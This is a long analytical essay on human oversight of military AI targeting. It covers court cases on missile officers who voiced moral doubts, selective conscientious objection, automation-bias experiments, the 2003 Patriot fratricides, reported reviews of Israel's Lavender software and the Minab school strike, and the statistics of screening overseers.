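In *Tilley v. United States* (1989), Judge Robinson describes the career of Captain Larry Tilley, who had worked with nuclear missiles long before he got into trouble over them. From 1965 to 1969 Tilley was an enlisted technician on a four-man Titan missile crew. He returned to the Air Force in 1972 and became an officer, and by 1980 his superiors wanted him promoted quickly to major. That year the Air Force assigned him to missile duty against his wishes. He tried and failed to get a different assignment, then attended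 the missile course, where he became class leader.

The trainees heard detailed briefings on what nuclear weapons do to civilian populations. After one of these, Tilley told two officers about his concerns, as the Air Force's reliability regulation required. He believed, mistakenly according to the court, that American policy allowed an unprovoked first strike. On 5 January 1981 a major briefed him on the policy, and Tilley said afterwards that he could "turn the key" on a valid order. One of the two officers recommended that he continue the course.

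Three days after the briefing, the Air Force suspended Tilley's training. On 20 January a general permanently removed his certification, writing that Tilley would insist on knowing about a launch decision and agreeing with it. None of the reports on his interviews recorded such a demand. The Air Force then revoked his clearance, forbade him to wear his missile badge and denied him a regular commission.

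A Board of Inquiry considered whether to discharge Tilley. The evidence against him consisted of the papers on his decertification and the testimony of three superior officers, who said they would not want him to serve under them. A lieutenant colonel who had supervised him testified that worries about using nuclear weapons were common among missile trainees. The board voted to remove Tilley for substandard performance, and he left in November 1981 with an honourable discharge.

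Tilley then applied to the civilian board that corrects Air Force records. The board found unanimously that the service should have moved him to another career field. In 1986 Tidal McCoy, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, overruled the board. He relied on an unpublished Air Force policy of discharging officers who had moral doubts about missile duty.

### How the Claims Court reasoned

Tilley took the case to the Claims Court, which hears claims for money against the federal government. The government argued that no court could review the discharge because a reserve officer serves at the president's pleasure. Robinson replied that the Air Force had limited this power through its own regulations and had to follow them.

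Under the reliability regulation, disqualification was "not cause, in itself, for punitive action", and the Air Force could not put an adverse mark on the member's record because of it. The regulation recognised that someone unfit for nuclear duty might work well in a less stressful or less critical job. If the Air Force could not use a disqualified member in his old specialty, it had to retrain him for a new one. But another clause helped the government by allowing punishment or removal for the circumstances that had caused the disqualification.

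Robinson called the regulation a safety net for people who obeyed the duty to report their own doubts. Without it, he wrote, "no officer wanting to stay in the service would likely reveal any moral compunctions". If the Air Force punished disclosure, an officer with doubts would face a "catch 22", because he would break the rules by keeping quiet and lose his career by speaking. The Air Force would also have to staff its silos without knowing who had doubts.

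The government answered that it had discharged Tilley for his statements, which the further clause allowed, and not for the decertification that followed from them. Robinson rejected this partly because the discharge proceedings began only after the decertification. One of the superior officers had also testified that disqualification from missiles amounted to disqualification from every Air Force duty, because "the stigma is too great to overcome". More broadly, Robinson held that a doubt voiced on demand during training, without any misconduct, gave no rational basis for finding that an officer had performed badly.

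Robinson accepted the military's position on who was fit for silo duty. He said in a footnote that a launch officer could not attach conditions to an authentic order, for example that the strike be wholly retaliatory or "a moral necessity". The footnote cites an essay by Dougherty, who had described Hering in much the same terms. In Robinson's view, the service could remove an officer from launch duty even after he had persuasively retracted his doubts, but it could not discharge him more or less automatically for having voiced them. He made an exception for an officer who voices an objection in order to disrupt the programme.

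McCoy had defended his decision by citing 49 separations of missile officers over moral doubts in fiscal years 1979 to 1985, about seven a year, to show that the Air Force had treated Tilley like everyone else. But Robinson concluded that, if the figure was right, the Air Force had broken its own regulation 49 times.

The 49 are only the officers who left, and the judgment doesn't give the total number who spoke up. If 60 officers voiced doubts in those seven years, the Air Force got rid of most of them, but if 600 did, it kept more than nine in ten. The figure is good evidence that the penalty was real, but it doesn't show how likely the penalty was or how many trainees heard about it and decided to say nothing.

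### How far the ruling held

The government did not appeal, but it contested Tilley's legal costs and lost. *Larry D. Tilley v. The United States* (Skelton, 1992) records that the appeal court upheld an award of $109,845.65 to his lawyers because the government's position had not been substantially justified. By then Tilley had re-enlisted, served out 20 years in the enlisted ranks and retired.

In *Gifford v. United States* (1991), the Claims Court considered the case of Steven Gifford, who had volunteered for missile duty. In training he learned that the war plans could involve a pre-emptive strike or an attack on purely civilian targets, and he reported that he could not take part in either. His squadron commander testified that he would launch at a purely civilian target because he "assumed" and "hoped" that whoever gave the order had found some military significance in the target. The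 commander called Gifford "useless" for being unable to assume the same.

The Air Force discharged Gifford in 1983. The court found the discharge unlawful, both because the Air Force had switched the charge against him at the last moment and because it had ignored the no-penalty regulation. While Tilley's case was pending, the government's lawyer had agreed that its outcome would decide Gifford's. The Air Force later refused to honour the agreement, but the lawyer told the court that he personally still thought Tilley's case settled the matter.

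The Air Force, meanwhile, had not changed its practice. In December 1989 James Lee, a new lieutenant training to launch cruise missiles, told an instructor that he was unsure he could carry out a launch order. According to Lee, the instructors had ordered trainees to voice such reservations and promised that they would not be punished. He then received a warning that the Air Force often discharged officers who voiced them. When he concluded that he could not work with nuclear weapons, the Air Force moved him to its public affairs office, where he earned praise. It discharged him in July 1990, three months after his lawyer sent it a copy of the Tilley judgment.

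In *Lee v. United States*, Robinson (1995), the same judge who had ruled for Tilley, held that the Air Force was free to discharge Lee. By then, decisions of the appeal court bound him. He could check whether the military had followed its procedures, but could review the substance of a discharge only if a statute or regulation supplied a standard. He found nothing in the regulation to show which causes justified decertification alone and which also justified discharge. For trainees, it even provided that those who failed should be "reclassified or separated as appropriate". The two officers' positions also differed, since Tilley had said he could turn the key and Lee had said he could not.

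Together, the cases give objectors much less protection than the Tilley judgment alone suggests. The Air Force has since replaced the regulation, so none of these rulings interprets the current rules. But they show that a better rule would have to state that a declared objection is never, by itself, substandard performance, and require the service to find the objector a comparable post. A general assurance that removal is "not a punishment" would still let commanders start a separate discharge immediately.

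Steve Jonak, a former missile trainee who became a teacher, told his school's newspaper, The Kirkwood Call, that when he realised he could not sign the final promise to launch, he spent an hour telephoning an officer anonymously from public phones. He kept hanging up and driving to another phone so that nobody could trace the call. The Air Force eventually gave him an honourable discharge, and he says he later found his name on a list of security risks. Nobody has confirmed his story, but it fits Robinson's reasoning in the Tilley case. An officer who fears the consequences of disclosure first tries to find out what they will be.

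### Conscientious objection covers only objection to all war

None of the missile officers could easily have used the ordinary law of conscientious objection, because their recorded doubts concerned nuclear weapons rather than all war. Under that law, which Department of Defense Instruction 1300.06 sets out for service members, an applicant must have a firm, fixed and sincere objection to taking part in war in any form or to bearing arms. Palmer quotes the same long-standing test of "war in any form" in *Time to Exorcize Another Ghost from the Vietnam War*, and refers to a Pentagon directive of August 1971 that authorised applications from people already in uniform.

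An objector's belief may be moral or ethical rather than conventionally religious. It must normally have formed or hardened after the person joined, and political or practical objections don't count. A chaplain and a mental health professional interview the applicant, and an investigating officer from outside the chain of command holds a hearing. If the application succeeds, the service discharges applicants who object to all military service and gives noncombatant work to those who object only to fighting. If it fails, the applicant can ask a federal court for a writ of *habeas corpus*, an order to release someone the government is holding unlawfully. The NLG Military Law Task Force's *Conscientious Objection Outline* cites rulings that allow courts to review the reasons for a refusal.

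The Supreme Court ruled against two selective objectors in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). Guy Gillette was willing to defend the country but refused to be drafted for Vietnam, which he thought an unjust war. Louis Negre, whose case was decided with Gillette's, was a Catholic soldier whose faith required him to distinguish just wars from unjust ones. The court accepted that such beliefs could be sincere and religious, but held that Congress had exempted only people who oppose all war and that the Constitution allowed this limit.

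The court's main reason was fairness. An objection to one war depends on facts and political judgments that change, and officials would have to decide which of countless objections deserved an exemption. They might favour people who were articulate or well educated. This is a strong argument against a right to leave the armed forces but a weaker one against a right to change jobs, because a commander can move a captain from one console to another without ruling on whether a war is just.

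Michael Izbicki was able to leave the US Navy because he objected to all war. He graduated from the Naval Academy in 2008 and then trained for submarines in Connecticut. A psychological examination there asked whether he would launch a nuclear missile if ordered, and he said no. After further thought and study of his Christian faith, he concluded that he could take no part in any war. The Navy refused both his applications for discharge as a conscientious objector. In November 2010 he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and early in 2011 the Navy gave him an honourable discharge before the court had ruled.

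The Navy's question worked as screening should, because it identified an ensign who would not launch nuclear missiles before he was sent to sea. But his case then took about two years to resolve. If he had objected only to nuclear missiles and been willing to serve on a minesweeper, he would not have qualified by law as a conscientious objector, and a transfer would have depended on the Navy's goodwill.

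### Objecting only to targets chosen by AI

A drone crew member might be willing to fly strikes but not to supervise a weapon that selects its own targets. An officer might approve AI-proposed strikes on radar sites but not on family homes. Like Gillette and Negre, both accept some wars and some killing, so neither qualifies as a conscientious objector under Instruction 1300.06.

An overseer could try to argue that refusing AI means refusing war in any form, because AI now has a part in every real war. This argument has a little support from a 1955 case, in which the Supreme Court recognised the claim of a Jehovah's Witness who was willing to fight at Armageddon, because the law was concerned with actual wars between nations. But the overseer would have to be willing to give up combat altogether, which rules out a drone pilot who wants to keep flying strikes.

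Germany gives selective objectors more protection. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff of the German army refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him to captain. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion, holding that the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience protected him and that his superiors should have offered him work he could do in good conscience. Pfaff's software was for administration and supplies, not targeting, but his case resembles that of a staff officer who objects to what an AI planning tool will be used for.

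Much of the public criticism of AI target selection by people who have used it has been anonymous. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, software that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers described what they and their colleagues had already done, so their accounts are important evidence about the software but don't show how an army treats an overseer who says in advance that he will not approve such a target.

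Israeli intelligence staff have openly refused work, although not over AI. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, published a letter refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected in particular to collecting private details, such as a person's illness or sexual orientation, that could be used to pressure people into becoming informers. Early in 2015 the army dismissed the signatories from reserve duty.

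In April 2025 about 1,000 serving and former members of the air force called for the return of the hostages in Gaza even if that meant ending the war, and the army said it would dismiss the active reservists among them. About 250 people who had served in Unit 8200 then published a letter in support. Both letters criticised the war without announcing a refusal to serve. In June 2025, 41 intelligence officers and soldiers announced that they would refuse. The army's response to each of them is harder to establish than the dismissals of 2015.

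Dismissal from the reserves is a lighter penalty than dismissal from a career, since reservists have civilian jobs to return to, and some of those who had refused may have been glad to go. It still does not satisfy the no-penalty view, because nobody offered the 43 signatories other intelligence work. Even a supporter of that view might hesitate to protect them, though. An officer who tells her commander privately gives him time to find a replacement, whereas people who sign a public letter are also trying to change policy and may encourage others to refuse. A rule could protect private disclosure without protecting a public campaign, and Robinson's exception for disruptive objections would give a commander grounds to treat the two differently.

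### Finding other work for an AI overseer

It is fairly clear where a missile officer could be moved, because most Air Force jobs have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. VanderMolen wanted to return to intelligence and, according to the summary of his hearing, felt no responsibility for how combat forces used the information he processed, though the Unit 8200 signatories did feel responsible for how theirs was used. An officer who objects to AI-selected targets may be moved to an intelligence job that involves supplying data to the same software, and as AI spreads through headquarters, fewer posts will be free of it.

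Narrow objections are easier to accommodate. If a captain objects to strikes on family homes, a targeting cell could pass those to other officers and leave the captain radar sites and missile launchers. A squadron could let a crew member fly remotely piloted aircraft and assign the autonomous ones to somebody else. Neither would need a new career field. This works only if the unit has enough people and time, so it suits the slower work of approving targets better than air defence.

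A commander may also learn about the system from private disclosures. Suppose three officers in one cell ask within a month not to handle targets that the software has drawn from telephone records. If only one had asked, the reason might be unusual scruples, but three may have noticed that the telephone data are poor. The commander will learn this only if he asks for their reasons before signing the transfers.

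### Stigma, false objections and quiet removals

A no-penalty rule can protect an officer's rank and pay, but colleagues will still know that she left. The officer who told Tilley's board that the stigma was too great to overcome was describing an attitude, and regulations change attitudes slowly. Hering told Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote about him in Slate in 2011, that he thought his actions were proper "but felt shame". For years he avoided many of the military facilities open to him as a retiree because he felt like "damaged goods". Hering also suffered heavy formal penalties, so his case can't show how much shame would remain without them. Pfaff's case is a better test because he won it and stayed in the army. He was not promoted again, which he blamed on his refusal.

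Moving to other work would do some harm to an objector's career even if nobody did anything wrong. An officer who retrains at 30 competes for promotion against people who have been in the field since they were 22. The service could reduce this disadvantage by counting her earlier experience and telling promotion boards to ignore the move. It could also let trainees withdraw without giving a reason, so that nobody would know whether they had a moral objection or, for example, a sick parent. This would protect objectors, but the commander would no longer hear from them that something was wrong with the telephone data.

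The opposite worry is that people will make false objections. If stating an objection brings a transfer without penalty, people who dislike night shifts, a remote base or a difficult commander have a reason to invent one. Tilley had tried to avoid missile duty before he said anything about morality, and a suspicious commander could take that as a sign that his objection was false. Robinson found no sign of an improper purpose. Gifford's commander suspected him of hiding his doubts so that he could become an officer, study for a master's degree and end up as a chaplain. The Air Force dropped that charge, and the correction board treated the matter as resolved in Gifford's favour.

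Whether an objection is sincere may hardly matter for safety. Someone who invents a moral objection to escape night shifts is a poor choice to supervise a drone swarm, and his commander should want him reassigned. The main problem is staffing, as it is under strict screening. The remaining supervisors must cover the empty shifts, and they will resent it, particularly if those who left have moved to comfortable office jobs.

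The service could discourage insincere objections by moving objectors to posts with similar hours and hardship and holding them to the same years of service. It could also test sincerity with interviews, as it does for conscientious objectors. But long interviews would bring back some of the fear the policy is meant to remove, since an honest officer can't be sure of convincing a sceptical board. Equal hardship is the better safeguard because it deters people who want an easier life without frightening sincere objectors.

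A promise of no penalty could also make disclosures more informative. When Tilley said, after his briefing, that he could turn the key, his superiors had reason to wonder whether he meant it, because he stood to lose his career if he said he couldn't. An officer who could keep objecting without penalty is more believable when she withdraws her objection, and her commander can keep her in the job with more confidence.

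Each transfer still removes a person with scruples from the pool of overseers, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that readiness to refuse is part of the job. Removing the penalty does not prevent this loss and may speed it up, because more people will come forward. Critics of strict screening could fairly complain that this policy would leave the same people overseeing the AI as one that punishes objectors.

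Transfer without penalty also makes it easier for a commander to get rid of people who might refuse an unlawful order. If he dismissed a dozen of them, some would hire lawyers, as Tilley did, but if he moves them to good jobs elsewhere, they have no reason to complain, and nobody outside the unit may notice that only compliant officers remain. McCoy gave his figure of 49 while defending a decision that Tilley was fighting. Objectors transferred without penalty would have no reason to bring such numbers into court, so an office outside the command would have to count the transfers and publish the total.

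## The case for fixing the system before screening the people

Some critics think a military service that wants fewer wrongful approvals should fix working conditions before it screens anyone. In their view, most failures of oversight come from speed, workload, poor displays and misplaced trust in the machine, which cause sober, loyal and willing officers to fail too. These conditions also persist when staff change, since the replacement for a targeting officer with scruples gets the same display, queue of targets and deadline.

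In the earlier example, an alert officer catches four of the five wrong targets that software sends her each day, and a heavy drinker catches one. Suppose a cell has 19 alert officers and one heavy drinker, and that the alert officers catch only two each when rushed. The rushed cell approves 61 wrong targets a day. If the service replaces the drinker with an alert officer, the figure falls to 60. If it keeps him but gives everyone enough time, the figure falls to 23.

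These numbers are invented, and the result depends on assuming that few officers are impaired and that hurry makes good officers perform much worse. The first assumption seems likely in most units. Experiments and a few incidents in war provide evidence for the second.

### Three minutes a target

An officer who receives 200 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. If she spends an hour on meals and breaks and another on briefings and the handover, she has two minutes and 24 seconds.

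A proper check might take ten minutes. She would find the date of the imagery, look for a more recent picture, confirm the target with a second source and see what is next door. At that rate she could check 48 targets in her remaining eight hours, and the cell would need five officers to get through all 200. She could also sort the list, giving ten minutes to each of the 20 targets that look doubtful and about a minute and a half to each of the other 180. That is sensible if wrong targets look doubtful, but a school that an old database lists as a barracks may not.

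None of this depends on the officer's character. A commander who wants officers to spend ten minutes checking each target has to supply more officers or accept fewer targets, even if every officer has passed an interview and a drug test.

Extra staff do much less for a person on the loop. An air-defence supervisor with a missile twenty seconds away can't divide that time among colleagues. For that post, fixing the system means better identification of friendly aircraft, clearer displays and tighter limits on when the weapon may run in automatic mode. The need for these fixes will grow if American forces move from approving attacks to monitoring them, as forecast in the April 2026 targeting doctrine.

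### From the recommendation to the missed check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can develop even in an officer who intends to check everything.

Suppose the software marks a building as an enemy headquarters. The officer reads the label before she studies the picture, so she looks for signs of a headquarters and finds some, such as parked vehicles and an aerial, which a school might also have. To tell which it is, she would have to open another system and look up the date of the picture, which takes two minutes. The last fifty proposals were right and the queue is growing, so she skips the check and approves the target. If the building was a school, she may never find out, so skipping the check will seem harmless and she will skip it more readily next time.

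*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of the bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as this officer did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

More accurate software can make the problem worse. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whose review Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right 95% of the time, an officer who checks every output will find an error in only about one in 20, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully.

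People also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, when they reject good advice from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Telling them to trust the machine less would not have helped. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing. The large displays in the combat centre didn't show altitude, so officers relied on what colleagues called out from smaller screens.

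### What the experiments measured

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security decisions used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for ten or seven seconds and gave an answer.

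In most rounds, participants then received advice from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, they did so about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds than in easier ones. Skill made a larger difference. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This gives the system-first view limited support, since a harder task made ordinary people rely more on the adviser, but the effect of difficulty was small.

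The main weakness is that the 23% includes people who used the AI well, giving up a wrong answer because the AI was right. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer in a targeting cell normally sees the software's proposal first and has no answer of her own to defend, so the experiment may understate how far she would follow it.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good uses of the advice from bad ones and counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could settle the answer.

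The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These shares include rounds in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%) don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

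The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. The cadets' figure looks too high. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of them, 236 cadets would produce about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 reported. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had no reason to change his answer, but the study may have counted him as rejecting good advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

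The cadets are the closest this research comes to real overseers, but they were students taking a voluntary survey for very little course credit. No lives depended on their answers, and ten rounds are too few for boredom or habit to set in. The public sample answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Older laboratory work suggests that these errors may be common. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed it about 59% of the time, while students with the same gauges but no aid noticed it 97% of the time. The students weren't pilots, but the gap is far larger than any in the aircraft experiments, and the task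 was closer to that of a supervisor on the loop.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

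Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a poor view of what else was in the air.

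A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army ran the Patriot largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq made only nine ballistic-missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even a very rare software error was likely to kill someone eventually.

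As far as is publicly known, none of the operators was drunk, disloyal or unwilling. They did roughly what the Army had trained them to do, and the PRP would probably have passed them all. A more sceptical crew might have held fire and saved the Tornado, but that crew could have died if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. The operators needed a better way to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

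### Reported reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who described the Lavender software to *+972*. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army knew from a sample that the software was wrong in about one case in ten. If the account is accurate, the check could catch very few of these errors, because a man marked by mistake would usually still pass it.

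The Israeli military disputed this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the conditions in international law and military directives.

Nobody outside the military has been able to settle the matter. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute the controversial results to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the reviewers may have worked carefully to a standard that let too many people through. Commanders set both the time for review and the confidence threshold, so if either account is right, choosing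 steadier reviewers would have made little difference.

### The Minab investigation

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation into the strike on the girls' school in Minab. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The results were still unannounced about nine months into the war, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a *Newsweek* analysis. Outsiders know about the human review only from unnamed officials, so it is weaker evidence than the Patriot inquiries.

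The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the investigation. They describe a series of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalize the targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating operations.

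The mistake about the school existed before it entered Maven. The building stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that officers at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

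The age of the pictures is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. That imagery would date from around 2019, but commercial satellite pictures show walls between the school and the base by 2017. Perhaps the military's pictures were older than reported, or nobody looked at them closely.

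The officials assign AI a limited role. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. If they skipped their own checks because no warning appeared, they made an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

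The defence secretary had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The teams' reviews had become a routine human check, though they were not mandatory. No team member reviewed the Minab site, and the officials do not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

If this account holds up, it strongly supports fixing the system. The officials blame haste, separate databases, missing staff and a misunderstanding about what the software did. They do not mention drink, debt or disloyalty. But a stubborn officer might still have helped. Evidence that the site had become a school was visible from above, and she could have seen it if she had insisted on a recent picture and been given time to ask for one.

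Blaming the system can also excuse people too easily. In September 2026 United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The system included the pace of the attack and the size of the review teams, both of which senior people chose.

### Failures that better design leaves alone

Supporters of screening can accept all of this and reply that design and selection address different failures. A clearer display won't stop a supervisor who has taken a bribe, and may even help him. Extra time won't help an officer who is drunk. The example of the 20 officers counts only missed errors, not deliberate ones. A supervisor who deliberately draws a drone swarm's hunting area around a refugee convoy could kill more people in an afternoon than the cell's careless approvals kill in months.

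How much this reply matters depends on the job. Haste and misplaced trust are probably a larger danger than malice in an officer who approves targets one at a time, but malice, though rare, matters much more in someone who controls a large armed swarm alone. Some design safeguards, such as software that requires a second person to approve any change to the swarm's hunting area, would protect against bribery as well as mistakes.

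Fixing the system before screening the people is also hard to defend. Connecting two intelligence databases may take years, while screening 50 swarm supervisors at the Air Force's nuclear rate would take about 160 hours a year and hardly delay any software. A service that waited for a finished system would never start screening, because software and tactics keep changing.

Screening could still hinder efforts to fix the system by giving false comfort. A commander with 20 certified officers may feel he has dealt with the human factor and leave them with 200 targets each. After a wrongful approval, it is also easier to remove the officer who approved it than to ask who set the quota. A service could guard against this by recording the time available for each decision whenever it investigates an overseer, and by treating an impossible workload as the commander's failure.

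Repairing the software risks making people rely on it too much. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But staff who expected warnings from the old version will expect them even more from the new one. If the tool catches nine out of ten outdated entries and people stop checking for themselves, the tenth will get through. Officers would rely more on their own judgment if the screen showed the date and source of every picture and they had to record an assessment before seeing the software's.

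### Selecting and training for well-judged trust

A service could also look for people who trust a machine about as much as it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's "AI background" increased, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and dropped to 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may overestimate what it can do until they learn more about where it fails.

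If that is right, a short introductory course might leave overseers more gullible than no course would. But the top of the curve rests on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and the percentages again mix good changes with bad ones. In the later comparison with cadets, AI background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, though that analysis covered only 870 rounds and didn't test for a rise and fall. The curve is a reason to test the effects of a training course, but it is too weak a basis for choosing individuals.

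More usefully, the cadets paid more attention than the public did to evidence about reliability, which well-judged trust requires. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no clear difference. The young members of the public barely responded to the description.

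Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the results, since every cadet studies how to work with AI, but they say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its cadets. The cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds, scoring 77% compared with 52% for the public, though practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. To separate the effects of selection and training, researchers would have to test cadets on arrival and again after several years, or give the training to a random half of them.

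The two aircraft experiments measured attitudes but not personality, so they don't support choosing overseers for being cautious, stubborn or conscientious. In the nine-country survey, people with above-average trust in AI relied on it noticeably more when told it had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to less trusting people. A selector who picked only sceptics might therefore get overseers who ignore good evidence that a tool works.

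Some direct evidence supports training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but nobody checked everything they should have, and the training did not remove the risk of following a false diagnosis. The sample was small and civilian, but a targeting cell could easily copy the method by planting wrong targets in practice sessions and showing officers which ones they had missed. The cell would have to repeat the exercise, because officers who work for months with a tool that is nearly always right will learn to stop checking it.

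## How well screening picks out the people who will fail

Supporters of screening believe it would catch the drunk or bribed supervisors whom better software cannot stop. This belief combines three claims: that screening removes people who are already impaired, that it predicts rare and serious betrayal, and that it deters misconduct because people expect to get caught. The evidence is fairly good for removing impaired people, mixed for deterrence and very poor for predicting betrayal.

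### Ten people among 2,000

Betrayal is hard to predict mainly because so few people commit it. Suppose a service has 2,000 AI overseers, 10 of whom will fail seriously. Its screen correctly flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,990, which is 199 people. Of the 207 people flagged, only 8, or about 4%, will fail seriously.

The screen is still useful if the commander treats a flag as a reason to look more closely. A flagged person has about a one in 26 chance of failing, compared with one in 200 for overseers in general, and 207 interviews take far less time than 2,000. But if he removes everyone with a flag, he loses a tenth of his overseers, nearly all of whom would not have failed, and still leaves two people who will fail in their posts.

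The same screen's flags are correct much more often when the problem is common. If 100 of the 2,000 drink heavily enough to affect their work, the screen catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 190 others, so about 30% of the people it flags have the problem. A programme's success in finding heavy drinkers is therefore weak evidence that it can find a future traitor.

### Adding a second check

The service could give the 207 flagged people a second check. If this check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will flag about 6 of the 8 people who will fail and 20 of the 199 who won't. Nearly one in four of those still flagged will be people who will fail, but the service will miss about four of the ten who will fail instead of two. The service could instead give everyone both checks and flag anyone whom either check flags. It would then miss hardly any of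 the ten, but it would wrongly flag about 378 people.

Checks are rarely independent, however. An officer going through an expensive divorce may fail four checks because the divorce has left him in debt, sleeping badly, snapping at colleagues and tense in an interview. A calm, solvent spy may pass all four. The checkers also influence one another, since a psychologist who knows that the commander is worried about someone will look harder for trouble. If the second check wrongly flags half of the 199 because it looks at the same debts, and catches 7 of the 8 true cases, under 7% of the people it flags will be true cases.

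A reliability programme combines several checks. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an official scientific review, gives good theoretical reasons to expect that a well-designed series of checks would detect more deception, but its committee found no serious studies of such combinations.

### The polygraph review

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The committee focused on the US Energy Department's use of polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. The PRP also uses polygraphs, but only for some posts.

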